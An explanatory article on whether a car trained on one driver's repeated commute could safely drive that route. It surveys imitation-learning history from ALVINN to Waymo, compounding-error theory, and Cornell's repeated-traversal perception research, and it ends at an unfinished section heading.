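# Can a car that has learned one driver's commute safely take over that route?

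## The idea of a car that learns one commute

A car that learns one commute is a proposed form of automated driving. A person drives the same route to work for some days or weeks while the car records its sensor data and the driver's actions, and after enough repetitions the car drives the route itself. It needs to handle only that route, whereas companies that run driverless taxis aim for a vehicle that can handle any street in a service area. The commuting car's safety would depend heavily on whether a person still watches the road. In supervised driving, a person watches and can correct the car. In unattended driving, no one is responsible for watching the road, even if someone is aboard.

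Ordinary drivers have come up with the idea on their own. On 12 December 2017, redpoint5 (2017) described it in *Autonomous Driving Idea* on EcoModder, a forum for people who modify their cars to save fuel. Factory painting robots, redpoint5 noted, often record the movements of a skilled painter. People then correct any small errors, and the robot repeats the result once the production line starts. redpoint5 suggested that a car could similarly have a "learning mode". The owner would make the typical drive to work a few times while the car learned the road markings, potholes and lane positions "before taking over".

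A few months earlier, a Tesla owner in Los Angeles had wanted much the same thing because Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had crossed the centre line near Sunset Boulevard. It had misread a stretch where two pairs of yellow lines separate the traffic. In *tesla specific suggestion email?*, the owner (iaw4, 2017) proposed a feature that would "record and learn my daily route", and argued that following one route again is a far simpler computing problem than interpreting lane markings in general. Chinese carmakers announced similar products in 2023.

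A recording of movements is enough for the painting robot because each car body arrives in the same position and nobody walks in front of the spray arm. On a road, only the layout, such as the kerbs and signal poles, stays the same from day to day, while the traffic, lighting and pedestrians change. A car that replayed yesterday's steering and pedal movements would brake where yesterday's queue ended, and would drive through a red light if it had been green the day before.

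In transport, the airport people mover is much like the painting robot. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that provides the industry's vocabulary, notes that driverless vehicles of this kind have run on enclosed courses for decades. The problem is easy because barriers keep everyone else out. A commute also follows a fixed course, but it has no such barriers.

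The post by redpoint5 lists things about the road and does not propose that the car literally replay the learning drives. It describes those drives as a "jumpstart" that would let the car anticipate some things it would otherwise have to calculate on the fly. The post doesn't say how well the car can already drive before the first lesson, which matters a great deal.

### What repetition could teach

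Repeated drives could teach a car three different things, and people who like the idea tend to run them together.

One thing the car has to learn is the place itself: where the lanes run, which signal applies to which lane, and where the potholes are. Repeated drives are a good way to learn these features because they are fixed and appear every time. The double yellow lines near Sunset Boulevard belong entirely to this category.

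The car could also learn the driver's habits, meaning preferred speed, following distance and choice of lane. In TeslaTap's *TACC Learns From Driving*, an owner suggests that Tesla's cruise control learn only these habits. It would observe how the owner reacts when traffic slows or another car cuts in, store the result in the driver's profile, and offer a choice between standard and customised behaviour. This might make the ride more pleasant, but it would not obviously make it safer, because the car could also learn bad habits such as rolling through stop signs.

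The car also needs driving skill, which is the ability to respond properly to other people and to events that have not happened before. Every commute requires some of this skill, but nearly always for routine yielding, merging and stopping. A commuter may drive for years without having to swerve around a fallen cyclist, so a car learning from that commuter would see no example of how to do it.

An unattended car needs driving skill. Knowing the route makes that skill easier to use, while the driver's habits are a matter of taste. A supervised car can get by with much less skill, because the person in the seat supplies whatever it lacks. A record of one commute contains a lot about the route and the driver's habits but little about the skill an unattended car needs.

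### The vocabulary, on ten miles of road

Suppose a driver commutes 10 miles each way. The route starts on a residential street, passes a primary school, follows a four-lane road through nine sets of traffic lights, dips under a railway bridge, joins a divided highway for four miles and ends in an office car park. The driver leaves home at 7:40 a.m. and starts back at 5:30 p.m.

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which two matter most here. Level 2 is driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person must watch the road and remains responsible. On the highway stretch a Level 2 feature holds the lane and slows behind a lorry, and the driver has to notice the mattress lying beyond it. Level 4 is automation that drives within stated limits and brings itself to a safe stop without needing a person to take over. With a Level 4 feature the commuter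 could sleep through all ten miles, or stay at home and send the car. If water has filled the dip under the railway bridge, the car has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself. (Level 3 lies between the two: the system drives, but a person must stay ready to respond when it asks for help.)

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so one car might offer Level 4 parking and Level 2 everywhere else. A feature's level also depends on what its designers intended, not on how the owner uses it. If a commuter dozes through two hundred uneventful trips using a Level 2 feature, the feature is still Level 2 and the commuter is still the responsible driver throughout.

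The stated limits are the system's operating conditions, or operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designs it. They can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a driverless truck confined to daytime trips along a prescribed route between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away. So "these ten miles, on dry weekdays, in daylight, below 60 mph" would be an acceptable set of operating conditions. The route is only one of those conditions, and a Level 4 feature works as designed only while all of them hold. It has to detect for itself when one stops holding.

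Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce what a human driver did in recorded situations. On this commute, the training data might pair each camera image with the driver's steering and speed, until the system reliably turns slightly left at 20 mph when it sees the bend by the school. Closeness to the human's path can be a misleading measure of success. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared it with a score based on which paths trained human raters judged best, using *WOD-E2E*, a collection of difficult driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo. Across 19 entries to a public competition, the two measures agreed only mildly. One entry, WayNet, was among the closest to the recorded paths but scored well below most of the others on the raters' measure. The test covers only a few seconds of predicted path and doesn't involve driving a real car, so it cannot give crash rates.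 It does suggest that a system can closely match a human's driving and still choose badly in difficult scenes.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. In his essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer with about thirty years in self-driving safety, gives the example of a car that has trained only on sunny days and then meets rain. The road may also still be damp after the rain stops, and a system with only "dry" and "wet" in its data may arbitrarily treat it as either. If our commuter's car records drives only from May to September, all of them take place in daylight, but the trip home in November is dark. Darkness is common, but it is rare for a system whose data contains little of it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) classes night driving as unusual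 in its research dataset because 88% of the scenes in its reference dataset come from daytime.

An edge case is a rare situation that a system's training or design did not cover well enough for it to respond safely. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, finds no unified definition of the term. It notes a proposal to use "edge case" for one condition at an extreme and "corner case" for several ordinary conditions that combine badly, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data, even if it looks common to a passer-by. His definition is the most relevant one for a car that has learned from a single driver. Suppose the driver works from home on Thursdays, when rubbish is collected. The first time the car drives the route on a Thursday, it meets a street full of bins and a slow lorry with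 workers stepping off the back, and there is nothing similar in the drives it learned from.

In principle, the solution to a missing scene is to add it to the training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines corner cases so that a case stops being one once it enters the training data. Koopman is less optimistic, because retraining on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it.

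### The rare events on this commute

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) filled several pages with lists of everything they had found relevant to checking a self-driving vehicle. The rare events on the imagined commute fall into four kinds.

| Kind of event | On this commute | What earlier drives offer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the road | Roadworks close a lane by the school; a power cut leaves a signal dark; the dip under the bridge floods | The normal layout, which helps the car detect a change |
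| Unusual objects | A mattress, a deer, a spilled load of gravel | A record of the lane without the object, but no guide to what the object is |
| Unusual behaviour by people | A passer-by directs traffic around a crash; a child runs out; a driver comes the wrong way | Some warning of spots where odd behaviour is common |
| Faults in the car | A tyre bursts; mud covers a camera; a computer fails | Almost nothing |

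Different kinds of problem overlap in practice, most of all at roadworks. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which turns dashcam footage into driving simulations, uses work zones as its test bed because one site can contain strange objects (cones, arrow boards), a layout that contradicts the map, and a worker waving traffic through. A car that has learned the road has to detect that what it learned is wrong for that stretch.

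The argument for optimism is that a car driving only one route has less to handle. Ten known miles contain a fixed number of junctions, and an engineer could check every one of them. The imagined commute has no cable cars, toll booths or foreign road signs, so nobody has to teach the car about them. Koopman and Fratrik, who give long lists of what a self-driving car may have to handle, grant that many vehicles will avoid some of the items by adopting limited operating conditions. Some odd events are also local and regular. Koopman mentions the chaos outside schools on the first day of term, and students who dash across a busy road from their buses a few minutes before classes begin. He uses these examples to show how much a driver has to know, but they also favor a single-route car, because a commuter passes the same bus stop at the same hour every day and the car's record of the commute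 could capture the pattern.

However, most of the rare events are not about the route. Xu and colleagues searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for difficult scenes. Software picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total. Intersections, debris and pedestrians were the largest groups in the finished collection. The search criteria for intersections have much more to do with blocked views, heavy traffic and other drivers breaking the rules than with the shape of the junction. Only the construction category is mainly about changes to the road. The collection doesn't measure how common each hazard is on one suburban road, because Waymo's researchers chose what to search for and drew on whole cities. Still, driving a route 200 times doesn't teach a car when a pedestrian will step out from behind a parked van.

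More repetition helps less than one might hope. *Dash2Sim* points out that even within fixed operating conditions, each extra hour of driving yields mostly common scenes, so rare ones become increasingly expensive to collect. At Waymo's rate, a year of this commute (20 miles a day, 250 days) would contain about a mile and a half of difficult driving. A situation can also be difficult when everything in it is familiar. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but it should wait for the road worker to turn the other sign. When he presented the 2019 paper, Koopman said that validation takes "so, so much more than just 'geo-fencing'", that is, more than drawing a boundary around where the car may go.

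Both arguments can be right, and which is stronger depends on where the car gets its skill. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a commuter who one day passes somebody carrying a disco ball down the street. He argued that learning to drive by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, whereas a sixteen-year-old fresh from driving lessons can reason through a scene that no lesson covered. Olson has a product to sell, and whether any car reasons in that sense is disputed, but his contrast helps separate two versions of the commuting proposal. In one, the car would already have a general ability to drive, acquired from many other drivers, and would use the owner's trips only to learn the route. This is the more natural reading of redpoint5's "jumpstart". In the other, the car would learn to drive entirely from the owner's trips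 along that route.

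## Networks trained by watching one person drive: ALVINN and its successors

Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a system that learned to steer entirely from one person's driving. It steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van fitted with computers, and by 1991 it could learn a stretch of road in about five minutes.

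Pomerleau (1989) described the first version in *ALVINN*. It trained on 1,200 computer-generated images of roads rather than on a person's driving, because collecting real images in enough kinds of light and weather looked impractical. It steered the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus. But generating the images took about six hours of computer time, and a network trained on gentle artificial bends did badly on a sharp real one. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) had the network learn from a human driver instead of artificial roads.

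### How ALVINN learned to steer

The network had only 4,950 connections. Software shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, and each of the 960 pixels fed one input unit. Every input unit connected to all five hidden units, and every hidden unit connected to all 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The 1989 version was larger, with 1,217 input units, 29 hidden units and 46 output units, and also took in data from a laser rangefinder. Pomerleau dropped the extra inputs after finding that the video image alone was enough to follow a single-lane road.

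Pomerleau trained the network to produce a "hill" of activity across its 30 output units, centred on the correct steering direction. A unit *d* places from the centre had a target value of exp(−*d*²/10), which is 1 at the centre, about 0.9 one place away and about 0.08 five places away. To steer, the computer found the most active unit and took the centre of mass of the hill around it. This point could fall between two units, whereas simply picking the most active unit would have allowed only 30 steering angles. The hill also made learning easier, because two almost identical images had almost identical target outputs. With a single active unit, a small sideways movement of the van could have meant switching one unit off and its neighbour on.

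During a lesson, a person drove at about 4 mph. The computer took the latest camera image as the input and the person's current steering direction as the right answer, then adjusted the network's connections by back-propagation, the standard method for reducing the error in a network's output. About 50 rounds of this took five minutes, or roughly a third of a mile of driving. The network could then steer along the same road at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed, including parts of the road that the lesson had not covered. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported runs of up to half a mile on a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, each ending at a dead end or a difficult intersection.

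This is very close to what redpoint5 asked for in 2017. But ALVINN's 30 outputs controlled only the steering, so it could not stop the van for a red light. The network had learned to follow a road, which is a small part of driving to work.

### What a good driver never shows

Simple copying nearly failed even at road-following, because the person drove too well. A competent driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so every training image shows the road from the middle. When the network eventually drifts half a metre to one side, the camera produces an image unlike any in the training set, and the network has no example of how to get back. Pomerleau had warned about this in 1989, before he tried training on real driving.

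To remedy this, Pomerleau used software to simulate driving mistakes. In the 1991 version, the software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to produce 15 views of the same moment, including the original. Another version also rotated the images by up to six degrees. For each altered view, the software calculated a steering direction that would bring the van back towards the point the person had been aiming for. One uneventful drive thus supplied hundreds of examples of the van out of position, each with the steering needed to correct it.

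Pomerleau's remedy depends on simple geometry. If the ground is roughly flat and the camera's height and angle are known, a program can calculate what the road would look like from 50 centimetres further left. It can't easily calculate what a busy junction would look like if the car had braked two seconds later, because the other drivers would have reacted to the delay. The remedy therefore covers errors of position on the road much better than errors of judgement in traffic.

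The other problem was repetition. If the lesson ended with a long straight stretch, the network received hundreds of nearly identical images with the same answer, lost what it had learned about bends, and steered straight ahead everywhere. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 varied examples and trained the network on the whole buffer in each round. Each time, he replaced 15 old images with new ones, removing the ten on which the network already made the smallest errors and another five at random. The random removals gradually cleared out any moments when the human driver had briefly steered badly.

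In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) measured the buffer's effect. A network trained with altered images but without the buffer completed the test road, though it ran an average of 28.9 centimetres to the right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. Adding the buffer reduced the average to 2.7 centimetres and the standard deviation to 14.8.

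The four highway miles on our imagined commute pose the same problem, because most of what the car recorded would be easy, straight driving. Someone would have to select the network's training examples, which Pomerleau's replacement rule did automatically.

### The ditch and the patch of grass

The most instructive failure happened on a dirt road with blurred edges and a distinct ditch along its right side. The network learned the road easily and drove it well in the direction it was trained on. When Pomerleau turned the van around, it swerved from side to side. He examined the hidden units and found that they detected the road only weakly. The steering depended heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left.

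A commuter drives the same road in both directions every day. A car that had learned only the morning drive to the office would see every landmark on the opposite side in the evening.

Researchers call this kind of error causal confusion, in which a network copies a cue that merely accompanies the right action. The driver steered by the road, but the ditch beside it shifted with it in every training image. The network was trained only to match the driver's steering, and it could do that by following either one. Traffic lights could produce the same kind of error. While the commuter waits at a red light, the car records hundreds of images in which it is standing still and the driver is holding the brake. A network that also receives the car's speed could match the driver in nearly all of those images by learning "if stopped, stay stopped", and then fail to pull away when the light turns green.

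Pomerleau found a more dangerous case on a highway. Throughout the training stretch, which was less than two miles long, a patch of grass from the median filled the upper left corner of the image. A larger patch meant that the van was further left and needed to steer more to the right. The network came to depend on the grass and made little use of the centre of the image, where the lane was. Pomerleau then tested it on 180 images, 32 of which showed a guardrail in place of the grass. On those 32, the steering error more than doubled, even though every lane marking was still in view. He concluded that the van would have left the road and crashed if the network had been steering there.

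Pomerleau first tried adding random speckle to the training images, a common way to stop networks from depending on accidental details. This made the problem worse, because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible, so the networks depended on the grass even more. He then succeeded with noise that resembled real objects. Three out of every four times it presented an image, the software added or removed a solid shape, usually near the upper corners, where guardrails and passing cars tend to appear. A network trained this way steered about as accurately on the guardrail images as on the rest. The method worked because Pomerleau had already identified what was misleading the network and could simulate images without it.

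More drives along one route do not help much with causal confusion, and they can hide it. Suppose a billboard stands just before a bend. It may stay there for years, and a car that steers by it will do well in every test on that route until somebody takes it down. Driving many different roads breaks such accidental links, because few other bends have a billboard in front of them.

Some changes were too large for any of these remedies. Pomerleau wrote that if a road grew from one lane to two, no network trained only on the one-lane road could drive it. He therefore trained a separate network for each type of road and used the shape of the hill formed by each network's outputs to judge which one suited the road ahead. On a familiar road, the outputs formed one clean peak. At a fork they formed two, and when a one-lane network received images of a two-lane road, the sharp peak disappeared. Across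 several kinds of road, the distortion of the hill had an average correlation of 0.82 with the size of the steering error.

An unattended car needs a signal like this to detect when it has left its operating conditions. Pomerleau used the measure to choose between networks, and suggested using it to slow the van when the peak was poor. He also added a simple map. When two peaks appeared at a junction, the map supplied an instruction such as "turn right", and the computer chose the right-hand peak. The van completed a 400-metre course with three junctions this way, using the map for the route and the network for steering.

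Still, a clean peak does not guarantee a correct answer. Pomerleau notes that other researchers had little success with a similar test on networks that read handwritten digits. Those networks often classified a random pattern as a particular digit with high confidence.

### Why small errors can grow

ALVINN's drift from the centre of the road is an example of a general problem that Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed mathematically in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Standard machine learning assumes that the situations a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. A car that copies a driver violates this assumption as soon as it starts steering, because each decision affects what the camera sees next, so the car's own errors cause the distribution shift.

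Suppose a drive consists of *T* decisions, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and that the network chooses differently from the human driver with probability *e* in the situations the driver meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the network's expected total penalty over the drive can exceed the driver's by as much as *T*² × *e*.

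The square arises because one mistake can lead to many more. The chance that the network makes a first mistake somewhere on the drive is at most about *T* × *e*. After that mistake, the car may be somewhere the driver never went, where the error rate *e* no longer applies. In the worst case, the network gets every remaining decision wrong, and there could be almost *T* of them. Multiplying *T* × *e* by *T* gives *T*² × *e*. Ross and colleagues note that errors do grow this fast in some artificial problems.

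Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the learner practise in the situations that it gets itself into:

1. The expert drives, and the network trains on the recordings.
2. The network drives, and the computer records the situations it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. For each of those situations, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
4. The network trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

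Now *e* can stand for the network's error rate in the situations its own driving creates, and the limit on the extra cost becomes *u* × *T* × *e*. Here *u* is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, as when the car drifts towards the kerb, *u* stays small and the limit grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If one wrong decision can ruin everything after it, as when the car pulls out in front of a lorry, *u* may be as large as *T*, and this advantage disappears.

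If the car makes 10 decisions a second on a 20-minute commute, *T* is 12,000. Let *e* be one in a million and *u* be 1.

| | Formula | 20-minute commute | 40-minute commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the driver's own trips only | *T*² × *e* | 144 | 576 |
| Correction in situations the car reaches itself | *T* × *e* | 0.012 | 0.024 |

In the theory's units, 144 equals an average of about 14 seconds of completely wrong driving per trip, and 0.012 equals one wrong decision in about 83 trips.

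These figures are bounds, not predictions. A real car would probably do much better than 144, since the view from a van five centimetres off centre is nearly the same and the van can usually steer back. The 0.012 is optimistic because it assumes the network's error rate is as low in the situations it gets itself into as in those the driver recorded. DAgger's full guarantee also includes an added constant and requires a number of training rounds that grows with *T*. Neither figure accounts for whether a wrong decision would cause a wobble or a collision. The theory does establish that a low error rate on the owner's recordings does not guarantee a low error rate when the car drives itself.

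Ross and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles the commuting proposal. A person drove laps of a single track in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, and a simple program learned to steer from the screen image. The track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. With plain copying, extra laps did not improve the program's driving. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the copying program often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

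A steering program for a game kart is far simpler than a modern driving system, so the number of laps does not apply to a road car, but the explanation still does, and it is a reason not to rely on simply recording more trips. To collect the more useful data, the car has to drive while its owner supplies corrections, so it must be allowed to begin making mistakes on a public road with an attentive person ready to intervene. Supervised driving is therefore part of the training as well as a safeguard. Pomerleau's shifted images provided some of the same information without the van having to leave the middle of the road.

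### Nvidia, Wayve and Waymo

In 2016 the chipmaker Nvidia returned to Pomerleau's approach with a much larger network. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained an end-to-end model, meaning a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a driving path or control commands. It used images from one front-facing camera to produce steering commands. The only training signal was the human driver's steering angle, with no labels identifying lane markings.

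*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes the network, which Nvidia named PilotNet. It has nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers that pick out visual patterns, and three fully connected layers that turn those patterns into steering. The single output is one divided by the turning radius, which is conveniently zero when the car goes straight. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives PilotNet's size as 250,000 parameters, about fifty times the number of connections in ALVINN.

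Nvidia still had the problem that a driver who never makes a mistake gives the network no examples of correcting one. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that the data-collection cars carried extra cameras to the left and right of the central one, which recorded the road as if the whole car had moved sideways in its lane. This is Pomerleau's remedy carried out partly with hardware, and it has the same limitation. The extra cameras show the view from a car that is out of position, but not the situation that follows when a driver misjudges another driver.

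In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), the British company Wayve used a different method, reinforcement learning, to teach a car one quiet road. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The network began with random settings and learned to follow a lane from one camera in only a handful of training episodes. All the trial and error took place on the car itself. This avoids the gap in a good driver's recordings, since the car learns from situations its own actions have created. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that the experiment took place on quiet countryside roads and took about a dozen rounds of optimisation.

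As with ALVINN, the car learned quickly because it had little to learn. Following the lane on a quiet road involves no traffic lights and few other people, and trial and error is tolerable there because mistakes usually do little harm. It would be unacceptable outside a primary school. When Wayve moved to complex city streets about a year later, it again trained its system to imitate human drivers.

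Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested plain imitation at Waymo in *ChauffeurNet*, and they made the network's task easier. A separate perception system processed the sensor data before it reached the network, and a separate controller carried out the network's chosen path, so the network only had to decide where to go. Even with 30 million examples, copying human drivers was still not good enough for complex situations.

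If each decision on the 20-minute commute counted as one example, one commuter would need 2,500 trips to supply 30 million examples. That is five years of driving to and from work 250 days a year, and all the examples would come from the same few miles.

Waymo's researchers got further by disturbing the recorded driving to create bad situations, penalising undesirable events and rewarding progress. The resulting model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. The researchers also removed the additions one at a time to measure the effect of each, and tested directly for causal confusion by checking that the model responded to the things that should determine its actions. Although Waymo had a great deal of data, it still added examples of driving that had gone wrong, as Pomerleau had done for a dirt track. The penalties also gave the model information that no recording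 of a careful commuter contains, namely which outcomes are bad.

WayNet's low marks from the raters in Xu and colleagues' comparison suggest that newer end-to-end models have not eliminated the gap between copying a driver and driving well. But the comparison does not measure how well current models have overcome compounding error, because each prediction starts from a recorded human position and the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

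## What repeated drives teach about a road: the Ithaca experiments

ALVINN and its successors learned how to steer. In 2022, a group at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, published three papers on using repeated drives to help a car perceive its surroundings instead. The earlier trips supplied only sensor data, with no information about how anyone drove, so the work is an unusually clean test of what a car's perception gains from earlier trips down the same road.

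### Forty drives around one loop

*Ithaca365* (Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-kilometre loop that the researchers drove 40 times. The loop is almost as long as our imagined commute and passes through a university campus, a town centre, residential streets, countryside and a stretch of highway. The researchers drove it in sun, cloud, rain and snow, and sometimes at night. The paper reports that the drives spanned 18 months, although *Memorize What Matters* (2024), which reuses some of the data, dates them from August 2021 to March 2022.

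The car, a Lexus, carried four cameras, three lidars and a precise positioning system. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, each marking a spot where a pulse hit something. Because the car recorded its position accurately, a program could line up the point clouds from different days. The 40 traversals (single drives along a given stretch of road) produced 682,217 frames. People labelled only a small part of this data. The dataset has road outlines for 14,750 images, object outlines for 7,000, and three-dimensional boxes around objects for 175 lidar scans.

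Repeated drives let the researchers outline roads whose edges were hidden by snow. They outlined the road on a lidar map from clear days and projected that outline into the snowy images. RTInsights' *Cornell Self-Driving Car Study Learns From Memories* quotes Carlos Diaz-Ruiz as saying that people can rely on memory when snow covers a street, but "without memories a neural network is heavily disadvantaged". The projection works only if data from the two days line up well, and the researchers discarded places where they did not.

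Training on the same loop did not make a network robust to new weather. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues trained a separate network to outline objects in each kind of weather on the loop. They scored the networks by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The network trained on cloudy days scored 48.0 on cloudy days but only 14.2 at night. In snow it scored 21.4, compared with 47.0 for a network trained on snow. The losses were uneven, since a network trained on sunny days scored 41.1 in snow. There were also fewer snowy and rainy images to train on.

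### Hindsight: looking up what was there last time

Yurong You, a Cornell doctoral student, was lead author of the other two papers. You, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, start from the problem that a small child some distance away may return only a few tens of lidar points. A small tree can return much the same pattern. But if the car drove past that tree yesterday, it has a dense record of it from close up. Their method, Hindsight, makes that record available the next time:

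1. The computer takes up to five recent drives past a place. For each drive, it combines scans from the next 20 metres of road into one dense point cloud.
2. A neural network compresses each cloud into a grid of 30-centimetre cells, with 64 numbers describing each occupied cell. The computer merges the grids from the different drives by keeping the largest value of each number.
3. It stores the merged grid by location. One grid every 10 metres is enough.
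4. On the next pass, the car fetches the nearest grid and attaches to each new lidar point the numbers that describe its surroundings.
5. An ordinary object detector uses these enriched points to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

The lookup takes about 3.4 milliseconds. A grid is about 32 megabytes before compression, so ten miles of road would need roughly 52 gigabytes in each direction, which is manageable. Training requires people to draw boxes on the current scans, but not to label the old drives. After that, the car can use Hindsight on a new road once it has stored some earlier drives there.

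Yurong You and colleagues tested Hindsight on two public datasets, Lyft Level 5 and nuScenes, rather than on the Ithaca loop. Both datasets already had repeated drives and plenty of labelled boxes, and they tested in places the training had not covered. The table gives average precision on the Lyft data for PointRCNN, one of the four detectors they tried, without and then with Hindsight.

| | Up to 30 m away | 30–50 m | 50–80 m |
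|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 74.0 → 75.2 | 72.3 → 77.5 | 45.9 → 56.2 |
| Pedestrians | 40.7 → 61.8 | 29.5 → 53.1 | 5.7 → 19.3 |
| Cyclists | 69.7 → 69.7 | 37.9 → 47.3 | 1.0 → 7.2 |

Detection of nearby cars improved little because they already return plenty of lidar points. Detection of pedestrians improved most, and the gain at middle distances could matter a great deal, since at 30 mph, detecting someone at 50 metres instead of 30 gives the car another second and a half to react. The paper's headline improvement of more than 300% applies to the hardest cases, where the starting score was close to zero. The score for distant pedestrians is still poor, at 19.3. On nuScenes, where the lidar is sparser, the overall pedestrian score rose only from 10.7 to 17.3.

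Hindsight needed surprisingly few drives. The overall pedestrian score on the Lyft data was 22.1 with no history, 31.4 with one earlier drive, 42.7 with up to two and 43.7 with up to five. The experiments didn't include 50 or 200 drives, but the score barely rose after the second. A version that recorded only whether each cell had been occupied, without describing its contents, still reached 36.4, about two thirds of the full gain. For this kind of learning, weeks of commuting may add very little after the first few days.

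### MODEST: labels from things that come and go

People still have to draw boxes around objects to train Hindsight. *Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2022) removes that step with a method called MODEST, which compares scans from repeated drives along the same road. Points that persist across drives, such as those from a wall, are probably background, while points that come and go, such as those from a passing cyclist, probably belong to something that can move.

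To measure persistence, the computer takes a lidar point and counts how many points lay within 30 centimetres of that spot on each of *T* drives. Let *p*ₜ be the share of the total count that came from drive *t*. The persistence score is

−Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ / log *T*

The numerator is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the points are spread over the drives. The score is 1 if every drive contributed equally, as with a wall, and 0 if all the points came from a single drive, as with the cyclist.

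The computer then groups neighbouring points with similar scores and discards a group as background if more than about four fifths of its points score above 0.7. It fits a box around each remaining group and removes boxes that float in the air, lie underground or are implausibly large. The remaining boxes, which are crude and miss many objects, become the first training labels. A detector trained on them finds more objects than the labels contained, because it learns the shapes that recur. The computer uses that detector to label the scans again, removes any boxes that contain mostly persistent points, and trains a new detector from scratch. The researchers repeated this process, called self-training, for up to 40 rounds.

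| Average precision on the Lyft data, all movable objects | Up to 30 m | 30–50 m | 50–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison between drives, 10 rounds | 49.9 | 32.3 | 3.5 |
| MODEST, first detector | 65.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| MODEST, 40 rounds | 76.4 | 64.2 | 47.1 |
| Detector trained on human labels | 82.8 | 70.8 | 50.2 |

These scores use a looser standard for box accuracy than the Hindsight scores above, so the two tables are not comparable. Under a stricter standard, the gap between MODEST and human labels grows, with MODEST scoring 54.1 overall and human labels 65.5.

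MODEST could find at most 81% of cars, against 84% for the detector trained on human labels. The figures were 63% and 68% for cyclists, 42% and 54% for pedestrians, and 46% and 65% for trucks and buses. Comparing drives mattered most for pedestrians. After ten rounds, a detector that had never used the comparison found 0.5% of them, whereas MODEST found 42.5%. But MODEST puts everything movable into one class and ignores which way each object is facing. A car would need both pieces of information to predict whether something is about to step off the kerb.

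### New roads, snow and changed layouts

On a road the car has never driven, Hindsight has nothing to look up unless another driver's recordings are available. A MODEST detector can still work there, because it uses repeated drives only in training and afterwards needs a single scan. After training on the Lyft data, a MODEST detector scored 63.0 on KITTI, a German dataset, compared with 71.3 for a detector trained on the Lyft data's human labels and 81.1 for one trained on KITTI's own labels. A follow-up paper, *Unsupervised Adaptation from Repeated Traversals for Autonomous Driving* (2023), describes using unlabelled repeated drives to adapt an existing detector to a new area. The method needed three safeguards to prevent the detector from reinforcing its own mistakes.

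It is still mostly a hope that earlier drives will help a car in snow. In ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Kilian Weinberger, Hindsight's senior author, gives the example of an oddly shaped tree that a car at first mistakes for a pedestrian. He hopes the car will recognise it on the second drive, "even in fog or snow". The Hindsight paper doesn't test this, because both of its datasets were collected in fairly mild conditions. Yurong You and colleagues note that a sudden change, such as a snowstorm or an accident, could make the scene differ from the stored history and cause trouble for the detector.

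The Hindsight experiments didn't test a changed road layout either, but one of them suggests that history that doesn't match the road can be worse than none. The researchers added random errors to the car's position, so that it looked up history from slightly the wrong place. With typical errors of 30 centimetres, Hindsight still helped. With errors of a metre, the pedestrian score fell to 16.7, below the 22.1 the detector scored without any history.

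### A skip on the road for three weeks

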